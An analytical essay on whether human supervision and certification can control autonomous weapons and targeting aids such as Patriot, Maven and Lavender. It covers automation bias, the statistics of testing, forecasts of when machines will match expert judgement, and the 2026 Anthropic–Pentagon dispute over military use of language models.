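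The difference in automation bias is more convincing, though training may not be the cause. During practice, cadets identified 77 per cent of aircraft correctly and the public 52 per cent, which is hardly better than guessing, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. Adjusting for practice scores should correct for some of this, but the cadets had also chosen a military career and took the test three years later than the public.

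The cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of trials when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, compared with 4.6 per cent when they described it as still being tested. Kahn and colleagues see this as well-calibrated trust. In the experiment, however, the description had no bearing on whether the advice was right, so the result shows only that cadets listen to assurances about a system, which the Patriot crews had also heard.

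A twelve-minute survey cannot reproduce months of watching a system get things right. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that found more automation bias with consistently accurate tools than with tools of varying accuracy. People may therefore supervise a better system less closely. The survey also did not test whether people miss a threat because the machine raises no alarm.

### What a veto is worth

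If a supervisor finishes a check before the deadline with probability *s*, and a finished check exposes a mistake with probability *d*, supervision prevents a share *sd* of the mistaken shots. For example, if half the checks finish in time and a finished check exposes a mistake 80 per cent of the time, supervision prevents 40 per cent of the mistaken shots.

If a check takes 90 seconds and the deadline is 60 seconds, *s* is zero. However good the supervisor's judgement, there is no time to identify the mistaken shots. The supervisor can only allow every shot, which amounts to having no supervisor, or stop every shot, which amounts to switching the weapon off.

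Extra time raises *s* but not *d*. The crew that shot down the Tornado had a minute but no independent evidence to check the classification against. Supervision works when a person has both time and a source of information that the machine lacks, such as a list of friendly flights or a colleague who can see the aircraft.

Supervisors who intervene also make mistakes. If they stop a tenth of the justified shots because they are unsure, a defence facing mostly real missiles may lose more from their vetoes than it gains. Hawley accepts near-autonomous operation against large missile salvoes because people who trust the system too little could hold it back.

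### Decision-support systems in recent wars

Decision-support systems leave the formal decision to a person, so they depend on the same kind of checking. Kahn and colleagues list several now in use. Israel has used Gospel and Lavender to recommend targets in Gaza. Ukraine uses Delta, GisArta and Kropyva to combine battlefield data and make recommendations. The United States has the Maven Smart System, which uses computer vision and machine learning to help identify targets.

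There is good evidence that armed forces use these systems, but much less evidence on how well people check their output. The reports that analysts in Gaza spent about 20 seconds on each target came from anonymous sources. Citing a later newspaper investigation, Kahn and colleagues think early accounts of checks lasting seconds were probably wrong. In their view, Lavender's use reflected how much confidence commanders required before a strike. Outsiders cannot settle these conflicting claims without the army's records.

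If commanders did set the required level of confidence, their choice mattered more than any later check. When they accept identifications that are right nine times in ten, a thousand approvals will include about a hundred mistakes, unless the people checking have other evidence.

In the war with Iran in 2026, US forces reportedly used Maven to get information to senior commanders in minutes rather than the hours or days it once took. Kahn and colleagues call such systems a key part of how the United States attacked thousands of targets in a short time. This is evidence of speed, but they give no error rate for Maven or any of the other systems, so we can't tell from their account whether accuracy rose or fell.

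Before that war, an American corps using Maven needed only 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If both handled the same number of targets, staff time per target fell by 99 per cent. Much of the earlier staff's work may have been copying and passing on data, which software can do without any loss of judgement. The comparison doesn't show how much time either group spent checking whether a target was the right one.

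### Deciding before the emergency

If there is no time to judge during an attack, people can try to judge beforehand. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) proposes an "advance control directive", in which commanders set out, before deploying an autonomous system, what it may do. The idea comes from the advance care directive in medicine, in which a patient states which treatments they would want if they could no longer decide.

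The commanders would first have to learn how the system behaves, through exercises, trials and simulations. A simulation could slow down a fast engagement so that they could examine each step, or speed up a months-long undersea patrol to hold their interest. They could also run a drone swarm many times to see how much its behaviour varied. The finished directive would work like a contract, and investigators could compare it with what happened. Devitt leaves the directive's legal content to others.

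A directive for the ship in the strait might let its guns fire automatically at anything approaching at more than 250 metres a second and less than 50 metres above the waves. This would cover sea-skimming missiles but exclude the silent aircraft, which flies too slowly.

Patriot's settings in 2003 were already something like an advance directive. Engineers had decided, without hurry, which flight paths the system would classify as those of an anti-radiation missile, and their definition was too broad for Iraq. People who decide early are free of time pressure but know less about the situation in which the weapon will fire. A directive therefore needs an expiry date and a narrow area of use, and someone has to withdraw it when civil flights resume or a friendly squadron moves in.

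The medical comparison also has limits. A patient's directive governs the patient's own treatment, but the people a weapon might hit have not agreed to the directive that governs it. An enemy who learns the terms of that directive can also fly in a way that narrowly avoids meeting them.

### Certifying a weapon as better than people

Cummings also wants the important judgements to be made in advance. In Technology and Society she argued that "meaningful human control", which campaigners against autonomous weapons commonly demand, is too vague to be useful. It could mean starting an attack from 4,000 miles away, or watching a weapon until impact and being able to abort the strike. Someone watching until impact faces the same time pressure and biases as a pilot.

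Cummings proposed "meaningful human certification" at two levels. First, a senior decision-maker would certify that a target is legitimate and under what conditions. Second, the weapon's makers and the armed forces that buy it would show that it can identify the target, respond to events and respect the rules of engagement significantly better than people in similar circumstances. They would have to prove this in rigorous tests against international standards that do not yet exist. She would also end the legal protection that US manufacturers have when their weapons cause accidents on the battlefield.

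A Tomahawk missile used against a fixed, well-mapped target meets her standard. In 2019 she thought that no weapon relying on machine learning to recognise moving targets would meet it soon. She also admitted that engineers did not know how to test such systems for errors or predict when a vision system would misidentify something.

### What faultless trials can prove

If a weapon wrongly attacks a harmless object with probability *p*, the chance that it makes no mistakes in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. A tester who sees no mistakes can rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, any *p* for which that chance is below 5 per cent. Setting (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n* when *p* is small, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

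Showing that a weapon makes fewer than one mistake in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 faultless trials. A single mistake raises the number considerably.

| Error rate to rule out | Trials needed with no mistakes | Trials needed with one mistake |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 |

Good weapons will often fail a test that requires 3,000 trials without a mistake. A weapon that errs on average once in 2,000 trials has only a 22 per cent chance of passing.

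Passing a test may also not be enough to show that a weapon is safe. At a rate of one mistake in 20,000 flights, Patriot would have had an 86 per cent chance of passing a test of 3,000 friendly flights. A weapon that barely met the limit of one mistake in 1,000 would have shot down 41 aircraft in the 41,000 flights of 2003. The standard has to depend on how many harmless objects the weapon will encounter.

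Cummings's comparison with people needs even more trials, because the human error rate is also uncertain. If crews fire at one harmless aircraft in 1,000 and a machine at one in 2,000, testers would need about 37,000 trials of each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of significance.

Armed forces could run that many trials in simulators. If each trial took ten minutes, 20 crews working eight hours a day would finish in about 39 days. Getting the crews to behave as they do in war would be harder. A crew that faces a possible attack every ten minutes will be far more alert than one that has seen nothing for 23 hours.

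The trials also have to be independent. If testers run the same software 100 times on each of 30 recordings, they have 3,000 results but little more than 30 trials' worth of evidence. Even if they see no failures, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/30, or 10 per cent. After a software update, they can't assume that the earlier results still hold.

Above all, the result applies only to conditions like those in the test. Three thousand trials over desert provide little evidence of how a system would perform over snow. A buyer who wanted the same assurance for every combination of ten kinds of terrain, four kinds of weather and five kinds of deception would need 600,000 trials. Even those would omit combinations nobody had thought of. The Tornado was shot down because of a hidden power failure, missing codes, missing radio equipment and overly broad settings,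 all on the same night.

Certification is therefore most practical when it is narrow. Testers could certify a gun for use against sea-skimming missiles in waters closed to civil traffic, where there are few kinds of object to test. For ambiguous targets, even a large number of trials does not help unless the mix of harmless and hostile objects resembles the mix in a future war, which nobody knows in advance.

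### Whether the standard is stricter than the law

The law of armed conflict does not require a weapon to be better than a person. Trumbull, the former State Department lawyer, argues that it requires reasonable judgements made in good faith. Armies lawfully fire unguided shells, which cannot recognise targets, if the commander has good reason to believe that only enemy soldiers are where the shells will land. A drone that recognised tanks slightly less well than a trained gunner could likewise be lawful in an area without civilians, although Cummings's standard would rule it out.

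The objection is right about the law, but a government may set a stricter standard for its own weapons. The law also requires comparing the alternatives, because the duty to take feasible precautions covers the choice of weapon. If a trained officer is available, has time and would make fewer mistakes, handing the decision to a machine is hard to reconcile with that duty. But the same machine may be the more careful choice if the only alternative is a barrage of unguided shells.

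Cummings's test should therefore compare the weapon with what the commander would otherwise use in each case, such as an expert, an exhausted crew or a cruder weapon.

### Delegating to keep control

An overloaded commander may have more control if she makes fewer decisions herself. In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) treat judgement as a resource that runs down with fatigue and stress and recovers with rest. They imagine a commander who can handle the present threats but would start making mistakes if the enemy opened another front. She could hand over a limited task, such as intercepting incoming missiles and drones, and save her attention for harder decisions.

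Automating the clear cases can leave a human much more time for the rest. If 40 objects approached the ship in the strait, the captain would have about eleven seconds for each. If an automatic defence dealt with 35 that were plainly missiles, he would have 90 seconds for each of the other five.

This depends on sorting the objects correctly, which already requires deciding what they are. Delegation is safest when the cases sorted as easy really are easy. If an airliner ends up among the 35, the captain's extra time does not help its passengers.

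By default, Wood and Rebera would not deploy opaque systems, whose workings users cannot inspect. They say a commander should first try more predictable software or pass tasks to other people, and should not use any system she does not understand well enough to know how it might fail.

They rely heavily on the commander's ability to recognise her own limits. Tired people often misjudge how tired they are, so this ability may fail just when she needs it. While rested, a commander could order in advance, for instance, that the automatic defence take over the response to sea-skimming missiles once more than ten objects approach at once. That would combine Wood and Rebera's argument with Devitt's directive.

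### What the Pentagon requires

US policy relies on both supervision and testing. Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon revised in January 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each shot. Kahn and colleagues still cited the 2023 version as US policy in May 2026.

The directive requires realistic testing, including against an enemy who adapts. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development begins and again before troops receive them, though the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in an urgent case. Some weapons are exempt from review, including those that defend bases and crewed vehicles or ships against sudden or massed attacks while an operator supervises. This exemption makes sense for a gun that shoots at missiles over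 an empty sea, but less so for a weapon used near friendly aircraft, which Patriot batteries have shot down under operator supervision.

The directive sets no maximum error rate and does not require a weapon to outperform people, so it requires less than Cummings does. Its central phrase is also open to interpretation. Hawley reports that air defence systems had operated for some 20 years under a similar requirement for "positive human control", which nobody had clearly defined. In his experience, officials considered the requirement met if a person was at the console.

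## How long until machines match expert judgement

No test can certify a machine that isn't yet good enough. Cummings has given several estimates of when machines will be good enough, but the estimates differ in both the length of time and what they refer to.

### What Cummings predicted

In 2014 Cummings wrote only that "it will be some time" before computers begin to approach human expertise, especially when uncertainty is high. In her 2017 paper, she thought it would be "many years" before AI could approximate human intelligence in very uncertain settings, such as the fog of war, but that letting a drone decide whether a specific target meets the criteria for weapons release was "still several years away". Chatham House's *Disruption Anticipated* (2018), a report chapter based on the 2017 paper, repeats both phrases.

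By 2021 she was much more pessimistic. In a podcast interview with the Carnegie Council, an American institute for ethics in international affairs, she said that AI should not choose to fire at a moving target and that she expected this to remain true for her lifetime. She took her first degree in 1988, so if she meant it literally, she was probably thinking of 25 or 30 years. This is the closest she comes to estimating that the wait will be decades, which none of these texts says explicitly. Her two papers and an interview from 2025 and 2026 give no date.

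Other people do talk of decades, but not about when machines will match expert judgement. Paul Scharre, writing for CNAS in March 2026, expected AI's transformation of warfare to unfold over decades. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, he said it might take several decades for the pace of war to approach or exceed what people can manage. War could speed up while machines still judged ambiguous targets worse than officers do.

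"Several years" usually means fewer than ten, and almost ten have passed since January 2017. In 2025 Cummings wrote that knowledge-based and expert reasoning were still beyond all drones, so by her own account the "several years" prediction was too optimistic. "Many years" has no upper limit, so only an early success could have proved that prediction wrong.

In 2017 she expected a long wait because research was slow, but in a 2021 interview she told the Carnegie Council that neural networks can never reason under uncertainty, because they only match what they see against learned patterns. If she is right, more years of the same research will not help, and engineers need a different technique. But this claim relies on the same premise as her earlier statement that algorithms "cannot generalize", which the experiments with rotated objects contradict. She was less absolute about cars, saying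 that engineers would eventually answer the open questions about computer vision.

### Recognising, judging and proving

A machine could recognise targets as well as an expert but still be worse at judging ambiguous situations. It could also match experts at both for years before anyone proved it. An estimate of the time left therefore depends on whether it refers to recognising targets, judging ambiguous situations, or proving that a machine does both as well as an expert.

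Recognition means working out from sensor data what an object is. Machines have long done this well enough to be useful for a few kinds of target. The Hoover Institution lists the Phalanx gun, the Patriot and smart anti-ship mines among the weapons that can engage targets by themselves.

Judgement means deciding what to do when recognition doesn't settle the matter, as with the silent aircraft over the strait. Cummings's "many years" refers to judgement in this sense. Her "several years" is more ambiguous. The sentence before it is about identifying a particular truck, which is a recognition problem, but the criteria for weapons release also include whether an attack is lawful and who else it might kill.

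How soon a machine matches an expert also depends on how alert the expert is. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2026), Cummings describes measuring people's brain activity during four hours of simulated driving and finding that it dropped, on average, after about 20 minutes. A machine may match an officer in the fourth hour of a quiet watch well before it matches the same officer at the start.

Proving that machines are good enough could take the longest. Suppose a navy has 20 ships in busy waters, and each meets ten ambiguous aircraft a year. A machine on each ship records what it would have done but has no control over the weapons. Collecting the 3,000 faultless cases needed to rule out an error rate above one in 1,000 would take 15 years, and engineers would replace the software several times in that period. Simulations are much faster but cover only situations their designers foresaw. Proof could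 therefore take decades even if machines became good enough within a few years.

A machine that can only stop attacks could be useful much sooner. In 2021, an American strike in Afghanistan hit a car with children in it. Cummings later suggested to the Carnegie Council that software could look for children near a target and steer the weapon towards empty ground if it found any. She thought this would not be very hard to build.

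Suppose that commanders plan 1,000 strikes and that children are near the target in 50 of them. If software detects the children 80 per cent of the time and raises a false alarm in 10 per cent of the other strikes, it will prevent 40 of the 50 harmful strikes and cancel 95 of the other 950. Commanders may accept the false alarms if they can try again later. The software does not have to judge whether the target is legitimate, so it could do this job without matching an expert. Not firing is the safe choice in such cases, as Cummings pointed out, but not for a ship that may be under attack.

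### How the examples from 2017 have aged

Cummings cited two results in image recognition to show how far machines had to go. One algorithm had identified objects with 15.8 per cent accuracy when choosing from some 22,000 categories. Other algorithms had reached 60 to 70 per cent with 1,000 categories.

The studies dated from 2012 and 2014, so the figures were already old when she used them. They are also better than they look, because random guessing among 22,000 categories would be right only once in 22,000 tries. The first algorithm did about 3,500 times better than that.

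Cummings wrote in 2014 that the algorithm behind that result recognised cats in images without labels, but in 2017 she wrote that the research had needed 10 million labelled images. Learning without labels is harder, so a low score on that task is weaker evidence about what labelled training can achieve.

Networks passed 90 per cent on the 1,000-category test in the early 2020s. This undermines the evidence she cited, but not her point that identifying a specific truck is far harder than telling a car from a bicycle. Suppose a city has 10,000 other trucks similar to the one an army is looking for. A system that always recognises the right truck, but also wrongly matches one truck in 1,000, would pick out ten wrong trucks and the right one, so each truck it picked would have about a 9 per cent chance of being the right one. To raise that chance to 90 per cent, the system could wrongly match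 only about one truck in 90,000, and identifying the truck would still not show who was inside.

Her prediction about driverless cars was too optimistic. In January 2017 she wrote that industry was about to commercialise them around the world. The 2018 Chatham House chapter kept this claim but added a warning that in March of that year a self-driving car in Tempe, Arizona, had killed a pedestrian it failed to detect in reportedly near-ideal conditions. Nearly ten years after her prediction, passengers can ride in driverless cars in several cities, which is progress but much less than she expected.

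How much progress self-driving cars represent depends on what counts as driving. In February 2026 Cummings argued that no company operates a true self-driving car, because they all rely on remote operators who interpret scenes for the car or take control of it. She told Physics Today that when a power cut hit San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped and blocked traffic while they waited for their operators.

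Remote operators can help a car that has stopped in front of a confusing obstacle, but they are too slow to save a child who runs into the road. The car has to handle such emergencies itself. Cummings explained to the Carnegie Council that operators face network delays on top of their own reaction time and see the road only on flat screens.

The comparison between self-driving cars and weapons is less encouraging because a car can often stop and wait for help. A company can therefore run a useful taxi service with software that handles most situations and refers the rest to a person. That arrangement would fail in a short, ambiguous attack, because the captain in the strait cannot stop the approaching aircraft while someone investigates.

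The crash figures don't show whether the cars drive better than people. Cummings attributed half of the self-driving car crashes in California in 2023 to possible false detections, in which the car brakes for something that isn't there and is hit from behind by another vehicle. Missed detections accounted for 10 per cent. A year earlier she had written that false detections caused only about twice as many crashes as missed ones, so the classification seems uncertain.

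She is concerned that other vehicles hit human drivers from behind in only about 30 per cent of their crashes, but these figures are shares of crashes, not crash rates. Suppose human drivers have 100 crashes over a certain distance, 30 of them from behind. A driverless car that had 60 crashes over the same distance, 30 of them from behind, would be safer even though it was hit from behind in half of its crashes.

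Another of her warnings has proved more accurate. In 2017 Cummings noted that aerospace and defence companies spent about 15 per cent as much on research and development as information and communication companies. She expected the best engineers to leave for civilian firms, and asked whether armed forces might lease critical AI services from Google, Amazon or Facebook. The Pentagon now relies on commercial language models, although the suppliers in the dispute described below are not the companies she named.

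So she expected too much of cars and, judging by the image results, too little of machine learning. Because these errors are in opposite directions, they give no simple way to correct her estimate for weapons.

### What drones in service can select

A drone can have a lot of autonomy without selecting targets. Suppose a pilot marks a tank on the screen, the enemy jams the radio link, and the drone follows the tank by itself for the last few seconds. The software guides the weapon, but the pilot chose the target. If the drone searched an area, found a tank and attacked it without a person's approval, the software would have selected the target as well as guided the weapon.

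Public claims often leave it unclear which of these a drone does. Russia's Lancet can reportedly select targets automatically. *How to Prevent the Guernica of AI*, from the European think tank cep, reports that Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, confirmed in March 2026 that real battlefield data was training targeting models in the Delta system. His confirmation does not establish that these models decide when to fire, because Delta can identify targets for human operators as well as for weapons.

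China is also working on such systems. Hiebert, in *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, cites Georgetown University researchers who analysed thousands of Chinese military procurement requests since 2022. They found prototypes of AI meant to pilot uncrewed combat vehicles and to identify and strike targets on land, at sea and in space. Procurement requests are good evidence of what an army wants, but they don't show whether the technology works.

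A wartime minister's statement, procurement requests and reports of what a drone can do support the view that armed forces are extending machine recognition to more kinds of target. But none of these sources is an independent test, they give no error rates, and they don't help establish whether a drone can judge an ambiguous situation.

*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, warns of proposals to use machine learning for autonomous targeting in ground operations and cities. These plans go further than the old air defences. Cities are full of people and vehicles that resemble targets, so they lack the conditions that let simple systems work at sea.

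Cummings sees the American insistence on human supervision as an implicit admission that current AI cannot make safe decisions. This insistence is some evidence of that, but a government might also want a person in charge for legal or political reasons, even if the machine made fewer mistakes.

### Estimating from earlier technologies

In 2025 Cummings compared how long three technologies took to develop. Development of modern military drones began in 1965, and armed forces first deployed the Predator 30 years later. Self-driving cars had four years of military research, through a series of competitions, and then six years of commercial research before Waymo's first limited service in 2015. Generative AI had no military research stage and went from a founding paper in 2014 to a commercial language model in 2020.

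She argues that drones became safe because armed forces spent years testing them, finding their weaknesses and improving the designs. Self-driving cars had little of this testing and generative AI had none, so developers still don't know when or why these systems will fail.

The comparison supports Cummings's case for testing, but it isn't enough to predict when generative AI will be ready for weapons, and she does not use it to set a date. Counting from 2014, thirty years would end in 2044, while the ten years that cars took would have ended in 2024. Three technologies are too few to show which timescale is the better guide, and Cummings points out that investment and computing power have changed how fast companies bring products to market.

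### What general progress in AI can show

Language models now do expert-level work in some fields where both the problem and the answer can be written down. In 2017 Cummings expected expertise to be the hardest thing to automate. She called recent advances in machine learning evolutionary rather than revolutionary, a description that is now badly outdated.

Progress has not followed the order of Cummings's ranking. GPT-4, a language model released in 2023, could discuss medicine and law. But in a study she cites, it planned a successful route across a simple grid only 10.3 per cent of the time, and 14.7 per cent when researchers had it visualise the grid.

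Her own evidence lags behind the technology. Most of the reasoning tests in her 2025 paper are of GPT-4, including one in which it carried out plans successfully without significant human help in about 12 per cent of attempts. She excluded preprints, which are papers released before peer review. This is a reasonable guard against hype, but review takes time, and companies may have replaced a model before the results appear. Newer models are much better at mathematics and planning, so her figures are weak evidence of what the best models can do now.

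Reliability is a stronger reason for caution. Researchers often measure a model by the longest task it can complete half the time, where length is the time a skilled person needs for the task. Models can complete only far shorter tasks if they have to succeed 80 per cent of the time.

A simple calculation shows why. Suppose a model has the same small chance of making a fatal mistake in each minute of a task. If it completes a task of length *T* half the time, it can complete a task of length *T* × ln(1/*r*)/ln 2 with success rate *r*. For a model that completes ten-hour tasks half the time, this gives the following lengths:

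| Success rate needed | Longest task |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 10 hours |
| 80% | 3 hours 13 minutes |
| 99% | 8 minutes 42 seconds |
| 99.9% | 52 seconds |

To complete ten-hour tasks 99 per cent of the time, the model's task lengths would have to grow 69-fold, or about six doublings. At one doubling every six months, that would take about three years, and reaching 99.9 per cent would take nearly five. High reliability could therefore arrive fairly soon if progress stayed that fast, although real mistakes need not follow this pattern.

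Even then, the calculation would not give a date when machines will match expert judgement on whether to fire. The officer in the strait has only seven and a half minutes, so the task is short, but it is hard because the evidence is ambiguous. A model that could write software for a week without a mistake might still be no better than the officer at judging whether the aircraft was an airliner.

Forecasts made in 2026 of when AI will match people at most mental work range from a few years to several decades. Forecasters disagree about how fast progress will continue and what counts as success. Their definitions of success usually involve tests or civilian jobs, which don't measure how often a system would fire at a harmless aircraft or let an attacker through.

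A useful forecast would need a question that someone could eventually answer, such as when a machine will match trained crews in the kind of simulated comparison described earlier. Forecasters would also need to know who will run the test and whether the results will be public. Cummings notes that armed forces are reluctant to share performance problems, so outsiders might not learn whether a machine had passed.

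### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026 the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, over how they could be used. Hiebert, a political risk analyst writing for a Canadian research institute, reports that Anthropic refused to license them for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous lethal weapons. The refusal on weapons was to last at least until the models could ensure that they would not fire on civilians or friendly soldiers by mistake.

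According to Scharre, writing for CNAS, the Pentagon held that it needed the most capable AI, without such restrictions, to stay ahead of competitors. In a January memo, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had already called for "aggressively identifying and eliminating bureaucratic barriers" to military AI, according to Hiebert. He said AI agents would do everything from planning campaigns to "kill chain execution", which means carrying out the steps from finding a target to attacking it.

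On 27 February the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which barred it from doing business with military contractors, and gave itself six months to remove the company's models from its systems. Hiebert cites press reports that hours later American forces used Claude in operations against Iran. Claude reportedly helped assess intelligence, plan strikes and simulate battles as part of the Maven system.

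As these accounts describe them, neither Anthropic's position nor the Pentagon's includes an estimate of when a model will match an expert. Anthropic's condition concerns readiness and, taken literally, requires more than any officer could promise. The Pentagon's case is about access and competition, and someone could accept it while agreeing that current models are not ready to choose targets alone.

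Both sides also have interests beyond the technical question. Anthropic gave up military business by refusing, but gains from a reputation for caution. The Pentagon wants to avoid depending on a supplier that can limit what it does. Only test results could show who is right about the models.

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon on the day of the designation. According to Hiebert, OpenAI's head of national security argued that the agreement was safe because the Pentagon could use the models only through the cloud. She said autonomous weapons need to run a model on the device, so nobody could integrate OpenAI's models directly into a weapon.

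This limit is useful for a drone that has to keep working when an enemy jams its link. But a model in a distant data centre could rank targets for an officer, and could in principle send instructions to a weapon with a reliable connection. The prohibition Cummings proposed would cover both cases.

Even if a person approved every strike on Iran, Claude may have exercised some of the judgement when it helped assess the intelligence. Scharre warns in his article for CNAS that AI might give analysts information that confirms what they already believe about the enemy. A model that did this on the Vincennes could have given the crew another reason to think the airliner was an F-14.

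### Readiness in late 2026

Cummings still opposes giving language models control of weapons. "There has never been a worse idea," she told Physics Today in September 2026. She said that a model can give different answers to the same question, and that people in defence, medicine and transport underestimate how much this raises the chance of a wrong answer. Setting a model to give the same answer every time would not solve the problem, because that answer may be wrong.

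Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of current AI, similarly wrote during the Anthropic dispute that using unreliable generative AI in weapons without people in the loop could be catastrophic. Scharre wants the Pentagon to adopt AI faster, but he also thinks the methods for checking that it works need to catch up. They disagree about how quickly to adopt AI, but none of them claims that current models can take over an expert's decision to fire.

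Cummings now gives conditions, rather than a date, for machines to match expert judgement. In 2025 she called for a well-funded national programme to work out when AI systems will hallucinate, a new science of testing and certification, and physical test ranges. She wrote that progress on testing had lagged for 20 years.

This approach is better than predicting a number of years, because the wait depends partly on what governments do. More money for test ranges could shorten it. So far the United States seems to be moving in the other direction. In February 2026, a month after Hegseth told the armed forces in a memo to adopt AI faster, Cummings reported that the government had significantly reduced the workforce that tests and evaluates its AI.
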